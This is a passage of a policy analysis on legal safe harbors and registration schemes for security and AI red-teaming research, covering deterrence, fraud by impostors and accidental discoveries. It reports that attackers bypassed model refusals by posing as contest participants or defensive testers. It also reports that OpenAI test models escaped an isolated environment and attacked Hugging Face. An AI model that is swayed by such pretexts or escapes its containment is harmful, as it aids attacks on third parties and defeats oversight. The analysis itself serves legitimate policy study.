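Academics got permission much more often than independents. In the main comparison, 13 of the 33 companies that academics asked gave permission, against 2 of the 20 that independents asked, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). This comparison leaves out 16 companies that may never have received the request and six whose exchanges the study team ended. But the companies academics asked were also much more likely to have a public vulnerability disclosure policy (15 of 33, against 3 of 20), which may explain part of the difference. With only two researchers of each kind, their personal reputations could also have mattered.

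Only two of the 15 companies gave permission without conditions. Four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that restricts what the researcher may reveal. CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of software flaws, advises companies to avoid these agreements because they discourage reporting. One company took eight months to grant permission.

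Asking can also leave a researcher worse off. Someone who tests without asking may be able to argue that the company would not have minded, but an explicit refusal makes that argument much harder. Under *Power Ventures*, the refusal may also help a company show that the access was unauthorized. The study had trouble recruiting people to send the requests. Three researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies.

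The study was harsh on the companies in some ways. They had no duty to reply, and many had no procedure for such a request. Nine asked for a phone call, but the researchers could accept only written replies. Three of the nine agreed anyway, and the other six stopped responding. A real researcher would have called and might have persuaded some of those six.

The results are therefore strong evidence against making researchers depend on a company's permission, but much weaker evidence against registration itself. A public agency that had to accept every complete form within a week would not leave requests unanswered in the same way, and it would have less reason than a company to demand control over the report.

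### Evidence from AI testing

AI developers can be just as slow to answer. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers often have to choose between waiting for an access program that does not reply and risking their accounts by testing without approval. They base this on the gaps they found in developers' policies.

In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues, along with other AI testers, also said that fear of suspension leads many researchers to wait until somebody else has tried a kind of test and then copy the method that did not get that person suspended. Suspension is disruptive partly because researchers use the same accounts for other work. A doctoral student who loses access over one jailbreak may also have to stop an unrelated translation study.

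Other researchers choose safer subjects. They may test milder attacks when more dangerous ones matter more, or text when images would reveal more. This deterrence is easy to miss because the number of published studies could keep rising even if nobody runs the most important tests.

Longpre and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed. It includes only people who chose to do safety research, not those who decided against it, had no access or were too worried about liability. It could therefore understate how many people are deterred. But the participants were campaigning for a safe harbor, so they may have paid more attention to bad experiences than to the many tests that nobody objected to.

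No 2025 or 2026 survey appears to have asked AI red-teamers how often legal risk stopped or changed their work. Stanford HAI reports that the 2024 open letter had 350 signatures, which shows that many people were concerned but doesn't measure how many tests they abandoned. HackerOne argues that legal ambiguity slows AI testing, though it has a commercial interest in the remedy.

An agreement made before testing might help invited evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that outside experts who assess a developer's systems under contract can narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of liability, and it proposes writing a safe harbor into the contract. Evaluators would then know in advance what they could safely do, but the protection would apply only while they followed the agreed methods. They would therefore have a new reason not to investigate anything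 alarming they noticed outside that scope.

### The archive of legal threats

As of July 6, 2026, Disclose.io's public archive, *Research Threats*, listed 75 confirmed incidents. No entry since mid-2021 concerns testing an AI model. This is some evidence that AI developers rarely make public legal threats, but it is little help in judging deterrence. A suspended account is not a legal threat, so the archive would not normally include the Midjourney case.

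The archive also misses many ordinary security cases. It includes only incidents that became public in some form, according to *disclose.io/threats*, Disclose.io's account of how it compiles the archive. Researchers may be unable to talk about a threat because it is still active or they signed a settlement. No one knows how many tests took place without trouble either, so dividing 75 by the number of researchers would not give a meaningful estimate of risk.

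The archive can show how badly a single case can go. Four computer science students found flaws in FreeHour, a timetabling app, gave the company 90 days to fix them and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. Police strip-searched three of the students, searched their homes and took their computers. FreeHour said its lawyers had advised it to report the students' email as a potential threat because it mentioned payment and a deadline. The students had followed the usual disclosure custom, but doing so is not a legal defense.

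In a German case, police took a programmer's computers after he reported that customer data was exposed. A court rejected the case in 2023, but he was later fined €3,000. According to the archive, he waited nearly a year and a half to get his equipment back. For a freelancer, losing equipment for that long could cost far more than the fine. A good-faith defense at trial would have come too late to prevent the seizure, but proof of registration might have made the police hesitate before the search.

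### Licensing and free speech

American law gives supporters of good-faith conditions a further argument, because courts are generally more suspicious of rules that block speech in advance, known as prior restraints, than of punishment afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, while leaving the people they defamed free to sue. Someone punished afterwards has at least been able to speak, whereas the public may never learn about speech that an official forbids.

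Two later cases involved permit rules that more closely resemble registration. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a mayor had broad discretion over permits for newspaper boxes on city property. The Court worried that newspapers would censor themselves to stay in the mayor's favor, and that this would be hard to prove. In *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down a permit requirement for people who went door to door to promote a cause. It objected, among other things, that the requirement ended their anonymity and prevented spontaneous visits. A researcher who has to give a name and wait before testing a chatbot could make similar complaints.

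Supporters of registration can reply that requiring it for immunity does not ban speech, because an unregistered researcher may still test a model and publish the results, subject to the same laws as everybody else. The state can also punish someone for breaking into a server, whatever they plan to write about it. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it does not prevent a private developer from requiring registration before it waives its own terms.

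This reply works well for developers' promises and for laws against breaking into computers. It is weaker if the state makes ordinary prompting a crime and then lets an official choose who is exempt. In *Lakewood*, the dissent argued that a city that could ban newspaper boxes could also license them at its discretion. The majority disagreed, because a selective permit gives an official power over critics that a general ban does not. By that reasoning, a register open to anyone who supplied a name would be easier to defend than one that admitted only "suitable" researchers, although in *Watchtower* the Court struck down even a simple permit requirement. Courts have not settled whether testing a model is close enough to speech for these cases to apply.

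Good-faith conditions also leave room for prior restraints, which are court orders that bar speech in advance. In 2008, a court temporarily barred three students from discussing flaws in the Boston area's transit fare cards. In 2024, Columbus, Ohio, won a restraining order against Connor Goodwolf, who had told a television station what hackers had stolen from the city. Neither case involved a register. A safe harbor that protects testing but allows such orders would still leave some researchers unable to warn others.

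### What a direct comparison would need

No study seems to have compared the two designs directly. A comparison would be difficult because AI testing has few mature examples of either. Developers' vetting programs mainly change what a model will do for a user, and HackerOne's AI safe harbor dates only from January 2026. A more basic difficulty is that the tests researchers were deterred from running leave no record.

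Counting reports of flaws before and after a new law would not reliably show whether the law deters research. *Above the Parapets* cites 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported finding in 281 open-source projects, and a surge like that could easily hide the effect of a legal change. If Britain adopts its accreditation plan, comparing it with Portugal would help a little. But the two countries would also differ in which techniques they allow, so registration might not be the cause of any difference in research.

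A survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could describe the same chatbot test to several hundred people, tell a random half that they had to file a plan first and the rest that they might have to justify the test afterwards, and ask everyone whether they would go ahead. The survey should also vary who runs the register and who judges disputes, since a hostile developer may deter people more than the timing does. It would have to include people who had considered testing an AI system and decided against it, whom most existing evidence leaves out.

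People do not always do what they say in surveys, so an experiment with real tests would be better. A developer could randomly divide 600 volunteers into three groups. The first would need approval for each test plan, the second would only have to file a plan, and the third would only have to follow good-faith rules. Everyone would get the same promises about lawsuits and account suspensions. An outside team would record what each person wanted to test at the start and what they had actually tested six months later. These records would show whether people had switched to less sensitive tests, for example from questions about nerve agents to requests for rude jokes.

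Even this experiment would probably underestimate deterrence. The researchers who most distrust the developer would be unlikely to volunteer, and an experiment that relies on a developer's promise can't measure how fear of prosecution would change people's behavior.

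## Malicious actors who claim to be researchers

If the rules let a nurse test a chatbot without asking anyone, a fraudster can claim that he was only testing it. British ministers have cited this risk when resisting a legal defense for security researchers, and AI developers cite it to justify vetting. Whether they are right depends on what the fraudster lies about and when he does so.

### Three kinds of abuse

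Some people pose as researchers to get help or access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to find weaknesses in a computer the group had already broken into. Gemini declined. The group then claimed to be taking part in a security contest, got useful answers, and repeated the claim when asking for help with phishing and other attacks. An Iranian state-sponsored group posed as a student with a final project, or claimed to be writing a paper. Google notes that the contest questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

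In the best-known case, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The group's operators told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was doing defensive testing.

These groups were using AI to attack other people's systems rather than red-teaming the AI itself. They also lied to a model, not to a registrar or a court. The cases show that it is easy to pose as a researcher when nobody checks, but they don't show that a legal safe harbor would have protected the attackers.

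Some malicious actors invent a research purpose after getting caught. A fraudster whose account has been suspended can say he was about to report the flaw. Public examples from AI are scarce, perhaps because developers rarely publish the excuses of people they ban. In ordinary computer security, the victim sometimes supplies the excuse, as Uber did in 2016 when it paid two data thieves through its bug bounty program as if they were researchers.

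People who do real research and also misuse the results are the hardest to classify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. It also describes a group in China that found unknown flaws in security products and confirmed them in its own lab, while targeting about fifty organizations. Two of its members were undergraduates in computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. Both students could have qualified for a register that required only a university affiliation.

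The two designs are vulnerable to different abuses:

| Abuse | Registration before testing | Good-faith conditions judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a researcher | Vulnerable, because an impostor who passes gets whatever registration unlocks | Little to gain, unless the developer must keep accounts open until a review |
| Inventing a research purpose later | Mostly safe, because the fraudster has no earlier registration to point to | Vulnerable when the evidence of intent is thin |
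| Misusing real research | Vulnerable, because everything on the application may be true | Vulnerable only if nobody discovers the misuse |

A fraudster could register before starting, in case he was caught. But he would have to give a name, real or false, and would leave a record that investigators could compare with what he did.

### The loophole argument

On January 28, 2025, the House of Lords debated amendments that would have given security researchers a defense under the Computer Misuse Act. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that police feared criminals would break into systems "under the pretext of identifying vulnerabilities". According to Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws* (2025), he warned that the change could create "a loophole for cyber criminals to exploit" and leave the police to work out whether someone had acted in the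 public interest. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign responds to withdrawal of amendment to update Computer Misuse Act* records that Lord Holmes, who had proposed the amendments, withdrew them at Vallance's request.

The previous government had given the same warning in February 2024, when it also mentioned hostile states (Parallel Parliament's *Computer Systems* (2024)). But Vallance's own 2023 review for the government recommended a statutory defense, according to *An Accreditation Model for Private Sector Offensive Cyber Operations*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. He told the Lords that this recommendation was still under consideration, so he seems to have been objecting only to a defense without "robust safeguards and oversight".

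Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor for AI research whose conditions are judged afterwards would add no protection for malicious use, an argument they take from Abdo and colleagues' work on social media. The safe harbor covers only people who followed its rules and can justify what they did. Someone who gets a chatbot to write phishing emails and then sends them has broken the rules, so the developer can still sue him.

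A good-faith research defense would give malicious actors little cover in lawsuits and prosecutions, but it would give them some, at least in criminal cases. Under the current Computer Misuse Act, a good motive does not excuse unauthorized access. If the law included a research defense, intruders could argue that their motives were good, and a few guilty people with plausible stories would presumably be acquitted.

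How many malicious actors avoid conviction by claiming to be researchers depends largely on who has to prove good faith, and the amendments Vallance opposed put that burden on the accused. His point about police time is stronger, because officers would have to investigate the claim no matter who had the burden of proof in court.

The loophole also helps only people who might otherwise be caught and convicted. A hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service and operates from a country that will not extradite him gains very little from a new defense in a British court.

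### Prosecutions abroad

Industry sources told The Record in May 2026 that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States all had less restrictive laws than Britain, and that none had reported trouble with prosecutions. If research defenses shelter criminals, countries that protect researchers should have such trouble. The Home Office said it was talking to its counterparts abroad about their approaches.

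This is weak evidence for a broad defense. It comes from people who want the law changed, and nobody appears to have published how many defendants claimed to be researchers or what happened to them. The five countries also protect researchers in different ways. The United States and the Netherlands rely largely on guidance to prosecutors, who remain free to charge anyone they think is lying. Lord Holmes, writing in Computer Weekly, listed Belgium, Germany and Malta as still amending their laws. Germany's law was strict enough for a court to fine the programmer who reported exposed customer data.

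Portugal's exemption would be a better test because it is part of criminal law, but few cases are likely to have reached a verdict since it took effect in April 2026.

Still, the lack of complaints is some evidence that even limited protection has not caused serious problems. Police forces usually say so when a law gets in their way, and the American policy dates from 2022, so somebody would probably have noticed by now. All of this experience comes from ordinary security research, and there is no comparable record for AI testing.

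### When the harm comes before the review

The reply from Longpre and colleagues works less well for account suspensions, because a developer may be helping an ongoing attack if it leaves a suspicious account open while someone decides whether the user is a real researcher.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign, and banned accounts as it found them. If a rule had made it wait for an outside reviewer before each ban, perhaps for the 30 days that Appendix C of the safe harbor paper suggests for an appeal, the attackers could have continued for weeks. A later finding of bad faith would not have recovered any stolen data.

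Longpre and colleagues recognize that account protection must separate researchers from malicious actors without a notable burden on the developer. They expect asking a university to vouch for the work would "likely rule out the vast majority of malicious actors". This is plausible for people who invent an affiliation, but Longpre and colleagues offer no data and say the trade-offs with misuse need more empirical study.

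A university's confirmation that a researcher is genuine also doesn't help if somebody else is using her account. Appendix C matches accounts to registration forms by API key, and criminals steal API keys. Anthropic reports that one political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, which made the activity appear to come from the keys' owners. A thief who took a registered researcher's key would get her protection too. The company would therefore still need to compare the prompts with the registered plan, which it can do only if researchers register projects. A list of approved people would not show that the account of someone who studies phishing was suddenly being used to attack a bank.

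Some criminals deliberately target approved testers. According to the same report, groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but did not get it.

How much an impostor gains depends on what the protection allows. If a developer only promises not to suspend researchers' accounts, an impostor gets more time with the same model everyone else uses, with the same refusals. Developers' vetting programs relax some of those refusals, so admitting an impostor to one is more dangerous, and it makes sense to check applicants more carefully.

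Longpre and colleagues point out that strict account rules can also reduce safety by deterring researchers from studying flaws that malicious users are already exploiting.

### What a screen would catch

Even a fairly accurate screen can turn away many more researchers than criminals. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to test a model and 100 of them (1%) are malicious. A screening process that catches 80% of the malicious applicants rejects 80 and admits 20. If it also wrongly rejects 10% of the 9,900 genuine researchers, they make up 990 of the 1,070 people rejected, or more than 90%.

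The result changes a great deal with the share of applicants who are malicious, known as the base rate:

| Malicious share of applicants | Malicious applicants admitted | Genuine applicants rejected | Genuine applicants rejected for each malicious one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 999 | 125 |
| 1% | 20 | 990 | 12 |
| 10% | 200 | 900 | 1 |

This screen rejects more genuine applicants than malicious ones when fewer than about one applicant in nine is malicious. No developer appears to have published the actual share of malicious applicants among AI testers. It probably depends on what the program offers, since one that unlocks help with hacking should attract more criminals than one that only protects people from lawsuits.

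Rejecting 12 researchers to stop one malicious applicant could still be worthwhile, depending on the harm the applicant could do. Most people would accept the trade if he might get help with a nerve agent, but the screen does more harm than good if he might only get the model to produce rude jokes.

The example also makes the screen look more effective by assuming that people apply only once. If rejected applicants could reapply under new names, and each check were independent of the last, nearly half of the malicious applicants would get in within three attempts.

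The 20 who get through would not necessarily be the least dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The most dangerous users often didn't stand out in the number or type of techniques they used. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A screen that treated expertise as a warning sign would therefore miss many of the worst users and reject many good researchers. The study can't show how well a better screen would work, because it included no genuine researchers for comparison.

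In some fields, malicious actors may look no different from genuine researchers. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used its models for biology that could serve medicine or weapons, such as work on making a virus spread more easily. It does not accuse the scientists of intending harm, but says that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work. It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help is through programs for trusted users.

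That conclusion doesn't follow on its own, because a registrar can't detect intent any better than a filter can. Registration can add an institution that is accountable for the work and a record of the scientist's stated purpose. But some of these scientists did work at real laboratories, and in one case Anthropic was worried partly because a military institute would do the research. A register that checked only their employment would have accepted them. Someone would also have to decide which laboratories to trust, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of who that should be, because it runs its own vetting program.

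### What later judgment needs

Judging people afterwards deters abuse only if somebody notices it, finds out who did it and can impose an effective penalty. A weakness at any stage reduces the deterrent. In a hypothetical case where a developer detected half of the abusers, identified half of those it detected and could effectively penalize half of those it identified, only one abuser in eight would face an effective penalty.

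Developers can detect abuse most easily when they run the model themselves and can see the prompts. Nobody can monitor a model that people have downloaded to their own machines, so the developer usually learns of its abuse only from the effects.

Identifying malicious actors is harder. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. The fraudulent accounts were most often set up through educational accounts, security research programs and startups, and Anthropic said it had tightened verification for all three. A register with weak identity checks can be worse than no register, because staff may trust an account more once it is labeled as a researcher's.

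The penalty may be the weakest part. A lawsuit is a serious threat to a freelancer with savings and a home address, but not to a foreign intelligence officer. Account bans are often no more effective. Anthropic found that resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In one of the biology cases, the operator of a banned platform returned within days.

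A ban penalizes honest researchers more heavily than malicious actors, because researchers usually have one account in their own name. Midjourney's blocks on Reid Southen, for example, would hardly inconvenience a network with thousands of spare accounts.

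## Testing and discoveries that nobody planned

Researchers like Southen know they are testing. Other people find a flaw while using a chatbot for something else, and they can't have registered a test they never intended to run. Registration also works poorly when a project turns up something its plan did not mention, or when an automated tester does something nobody told it to do.

Ordinary users are especially likely to come across flaws in AI systems. Finding a security flaw in a bank's website usually takes special tools, but anyone who types the right question can see a chatbot's flaws in its replies. The developer can't try every question in advance, and the same question can get different answers on different days. Longpre and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 100 million people a week in early 2024. If each had one conversation a week, a flaw that appeared once in ten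 million conversations would still reach about ten people a week.

Those ten people may not know what they have found. A chatbot that prints a stranger's phone number may have leaked it or made it up. To find out which, the user has to look further, and ordinary use then becomes testing.

### Two evenings with a leaking chatbot

Suppose that at 8 p.m. on Monday a bookkeeper asks a chatbot to draft a payment reminder. The draft contains a stranger's name, address and unpaid hospital bill. That evening and the next, she asks for more reminders in slightly different words and gets the details of four more people. At 9 p.m. on Tuesday she looks some of them up and finds that they exist. At 11 p.m., 27 hours after the first draft, she reports the flaw to the developer.

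Whether she is protected depends on the rule and on the stage she has reached:

| Rule | The first draft | Two evenings of testing | After her report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported UK plan | No defense, but probably no offense | No | No |
| Appendix C (account suspension) | No | No | No |
| Legal safe harbor drafted by Longpre and colleagues | Yes, if she then stops and reports | No | Not for the testing |
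| Justice Department policy | Probably no offense | Probably | Probably |
| Belgian law | Yes, if she meets every condition | Yes, if the testing was proportionate | Not until she also notifies the national authority |

The British defense would not cover her because she has no accreditation and was not scanning. She probably would not need it for the first draft, since the Computer Misuse Act punishes only people who know their access is unauthorized. By Tuesday she knew she might be asking for other people's records, so a prosecutor would have a better argument.

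Under Appendix C, the developer could suspend her as soon as its filter flagged her account, because she had not filed a form. This might happen on Monday, before she knew whether she had anything to report. Her report on Tuesday would not make up for the missing form, since the procedure has no provision for late forms.

The legal safe harbor does not require registration, but it would still serve her badly, because researchers must stop testing and report immediately when a flaw exposes other people's data. That works for a customer database, where one record proves that the flaw exists. With a chatbot, she would have to report a draft without knowing whether the personal data in it was real. A better rule would let her check first, using as few people's details as possible.

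The Justice Department's policy is more favorable to her because it has neither a register nor a reporting deadline. A leak of personal data is clearly a security flaw, and she tested it to find out whether it was real. Her case would be weaker if she had collected 500 people's details, because the policy calls for research designed to avoid harm. The policy covers only federal prosecution, so the developer could still sue her or close her account.

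### Belgium's conditions and deadlines

Belgium's law was written for people who find flaws in computer systems, whether or not anybody invited them to look. Article 23 of its cybersecurity law of April 26, 2024, as the Belgian Chamber of Representatives passed it, says that people who report a flaw commit none of a list of offenses if they meet these conditions:

1. They acted without fraudulent intent or intent to harm.
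2. They sent a short notice without delay, and no later than 24 hours after discovering a potential vulnerability. It must identify the system, describe the flaw simply, and go to both the organization responsible for the system and the national cybersecurity incident team.
3. They sent a full notice to both without delay, and no later than 72 hours after the discovery. They must follow the organization's own reporting rules, if it has any.
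4. They did no more than was necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw and report it.
5. They did not publish information about the flaw or the vulnerable systems without the national team's consent.
6. Before testing certain sensitive systems, they made a written agreement with the service concerned about how they would do it.

The sixth condition applies to the courts, the police, the defense ministry, the intelligence and threat-assessment services, embassies and consulates outside the EU, the most sensitive nuclear sites, the national crisis center and the cybersecurity authority. Belgium therefore requires something like project registration for a short list of systems and judges conduct afterwards for everything else.

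The listed offenses cover hacking, tampering with data, intercepting communications and breaching professional secrecy. Other offenses, such as burglary, remain punishable. According to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), the law took effect on October 18, 2024, and kept conditions that Belgium had set in 2023. The protection applies regardless of the organization's size or sector, according to Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law*, because it covers flaws in any digital product or service.

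If the bookkeeper discovered the flaw at 8 p.m. on Monday, her short notice was due by 8 p.m. on Tuesday, and she missed the deadline by three hours. But the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure* counts both deadlines from when a person knew, or reasonably should have known, of a potential vulnerability after a reasonable period of investigation and validation. If she reached that point at 9 p.m. on Tuesday, when she confirmed that the people existed, the short notice was due by 9 p.m. on Wednesday and the full one by 9 p.m. on Friday.

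The statute mentions only the discovery of a "potential" vulnerability, so a court could decide that the time limit began on Monday. The center and the public prosecutor's office jointly examine whether researchers met the conditions, which should give the center's reading some weight.

Her more serious mistake is telling only the developer. She must also notify the center, which runs the national incident team, and on the generous reading she still has most of Wednesday to do so. Professionals who test systems regularly can learn this rule once, but people who find a flaw by accident are likely to miss it because they would have no reason to know it. The developer could help by mentioning the center in its automatic reply to anyone in Belgium who reports a flaw.

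She would also have to justify involving the four extra people. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB* tells researchers not to extend a test if they can demonstrate the flaw on a small scale. It lets them copy data where strictly necessary, but they must store it securely and delete it when the reporting procedure or any legal dispute ends. It also advises them to log what they did. Two confirmed strangers might have been enough to prove the leak, though a judge would probably not insist on the exact number.

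Other parts of the Belgian system suit accidental discoverers. Anyone can use the procedure without credentials, and the center will keep a reporter's identity confidential on request if the reporter meets the conditions. Someone who wants to publish must ask the center for permission, but may treat publication as authorized if the center has not refused within 90 days.

Belgian law protects the bookkeeper only in Belgium, even if the chatbot runs partly on servers abroad, as many do. It also covers only weaknesses that a cyber threat could exploit. Those include a leak of hospital bills but, as in Portugal, probably not dangerous medical advice. The center notes that researchers who commit no offense do not need the protection.

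### Repairing registration

Belgium's notices serve some of the purposes of a registration form, but people send them after making a discovery. A registration scheme for AI testing could use similar notices.

The simplest solution is to accept late forms. The bookkeeper could file one on Tuesday night that covered both evenings. A fraudster whose account the developer had closed that morning would want to do the same, so a late form should have full effect only if it arrived before the developer or the police stepped in. The Belgian center similarly recommends that researchers report before the organization starts to resist or a criminal investigation begins. This rule would be hard on the bookkeeper if a filter flagged her on Monday, so a form filed after a suspension should still count as evidence in her appeal, even if it no longer protected her automatically.

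A researcher who has already registered needs a way to amend the plan. The doctoral student who registered a study of self-harm advice in Zulu found that Zulu prompts also got past the chatbot's refusal to explain bomb-making. If an amendment takes effect when she files it, she loses a few minutes. If somebody has to approve it, she could wait as long as she did for the original application. A developer could accept most amendments immediately and hold for review those that move into much more dangerous subjects. Hers would probably be held, but she could still report the prompt she had already found while she waited.

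An amendment should cover only work done after the student files it, since otherwise students could register tests they had already run. Frequent amendments need not look suspicious, because a dated series of them can show how one finding led to another.

Even a quick amendment leaves a gap between noticing something and filing. A grace period would protect limited testing in that gap, provided the tester filed or reported by a deadline. AI testers may need longer than 24 hours because some flaws appear only occasionally. If a chatbot leaks data in one reply out of 50, a user would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen again. Typing them by hand could take two evenings.

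A dishonest user might claim a new discovery every few days to stay in the grace period indefinitely. Requiring a report at the end of each period would discourage this, because he would have to report the flaw he was exploiting to the developer. The rule should also limit what people can do during the period. Someone checking whether a leak of medical bills is real needs only a few examples, not a thousand.

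General registration would not require a plan, so testers would have none to depart from. People would give a name and contact details once and could then test whatever they liked within the rules. A developer could make this easy enough for the bookkeeper to sign up from her account settings on Monday night. But she would have no dated statement of what she was trying to find out, and the developer would have no plan to compare with her prompts if somebody stole her account. General registration is therefore best suited to low-risk testing, perhaps with a separate plan for subjects such as explosives.

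None of these changes would cover the first draft unless the scheme allowed a form to apply retroactively. Whether it can do so depends partly on who runs the scheme, because a company cannot always excuse past conduct.

### Permission after the fact

The most relevant American ruling concerns ordinary computer security and people who were plainly not researchers. In 2016, hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They found login keys and used them to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and his staff tracked them down. The company paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, and the hackers signed a nondisclosure agreement that described the break-in as research. Uber was already under federal investigation over an earlier breach, and Sullivan did not tell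 the investigators about this one.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and of concealing a felony. He could be guilty of concealment only if the hackers had committed a felony, and he argued that the agreement had retroactively authorized their access. According to Courthouse News, his lawyer told the appeal judges that Uber could change the terms of its bounty program whenever it wished. Judge Margaret McKeown described the agreement as "retroactive pasting over".

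The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). Judge McKeown's opinion relies on the present tense in the CFAA, which punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization. A court must therefore ask whether the person had permission at the moment of access. The hackers did not, so nothing Uber signed later could make their access authorized.

The rule also protects honest researchers. McKeown reasoned that if a company could grant permission retroactively, it could also withdraw it retroactively, which could make a criminal of a researcher who had permission at the time of testing. Retroactive permission could also encourage extortion, since thieves could take data and demand a change in the bounty rules as part of the ransom.

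A promise the developer published before the test is different, because it already exists when the researcher gets access. The court did not decide whether a bug bounty program can authorize access in this way, so the question remains open in the Ninth Circuit, though the court's reasoning fits such a promise well. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium goes further and says that participants who followed the terms of a published disclosure policy can use it to prove they had prior authorization. Belgian law requires the organizations it classes as essential or important to adopt such a policy.

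A standing promise is the best protection a company can offer somebody like the bookkeeper, who had no plan and may never have read the policy. The Belgian center treats a policy as a contract that researchers accept when they decide to take part, and she could not have accepted it if she didn't know about it. A developer can avoid this problem by wording its policy as permission for everyone who tests in good faith.

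Conditions on what a tester does after access are harder to fit into the *Sullivan* rule. Suppose the promise authorizes testing only by people who report within 72 hours, and the bookkeeper takes a week. If a court judges authorization as of the moment of access, missing the deadline should not make the earlier access a crime. The developer could avoid the question by authorizing careful testing outright and making only its promise not to sue depend on the report.

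A company that learns of a test afterwards can still reopen the researcher's account and waive its own claims for breach of contract or under the CFAA. It can't undo a criminal offense, although a prosecutor would presumably hesitate to charge a researcher whom the alleged victim had thanked.

A legislature can let a form filed after the access protect a researcher from prosecution, while the same form filed with a developer may settle only the developer's own complaints. Under the Belgian law, for example, the reporter's access is not an offense if the reporter meets every condition, including those about notices sent afterwards.

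### When an automated tester goes too far

The bookkeeper at least chose each prompt herself, whereas researchers who use an AI agent may not know what the agent tested until they read the log the next morning.

The reported UK plan would require accredited researchers to carry out tests themselves, and officials had not said how this would apply to AI agents. The rule can't forbid all automation, since the plan covers internet scanning, which can't be done by hand. But an ordinary scanner sends the probes its operator selected, while an agent chooses its own next step. In that respect, using an agent is like directing a junior colleague, which the plan would not allow. Parliament could resolve this by counting a test as the researcher's own if the researcher set the target, limited what the agent could do and was able to stop it.

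The plan's duty to stop would still be hard to obey, because an agent can find a flaw, confirm it and exploit it within seconds, before a person has read anything. A researcher could comply only by using an agent built to halt at its first finding. Belgium's deadline poses a similar problem because it can start when a researcher should reasonably have known about the flaw. If an agent finds one on Friday night and nobody reads the log until Monday, the short notice may already be late.

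In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models broke out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

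OpenAI was testing its own models, so this was not outside red-teaming. But even though OpenAI had planned the test and could authorize attacks on its own test environment, it needed Hugging Face's permission for the models to enter Hugging Face's systems. A researcher who registers a plan with a chatbot's developer has the same problem if the agent gets into a cloud host or a customer's database.

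She might still have a defense to a hacking charge. Cooley notes that the CFAA covers only intentional access, so she could argue that she had told the agent to test only the chatbot, and her registered plan would support that. The argument would be much weaker if she noticed what the agent was doing and let it continue. The company the agent broke into could also sue her for negligence, which does not require intent.

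California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a plaintiff can sue without raising the question of intent. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. It also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

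The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. California is unlikely to bring such a case against a graduate student, but its legal theory matters to anyone who tests with agents. A safe harbor that covers only hacking offenses would not stop a claim based on careless preparation.

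A plan could even help the other side prove such a claim. Bonta points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for the company to say that nobody foresaw this. A researcher who writes in her plan that the agent might reach the internet has also shown that she knew about the danger, so she should disconnect the agent from the internet before she starts.

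## The cost of checking everyone or only disputed cases

A researcher can disconnect an agent from the internet in a few minutes, but officials would need staff and time to confirm in advance that every researcher had done so, and most would never have caused trouble anyway. Judging conduct afterwards costs nothing when a test goes smoothly, but each dispute can be expensive and some harm can't be undone. Economists have studied the same choice in controlling accidents and pollution.

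### Shavell's four considerations

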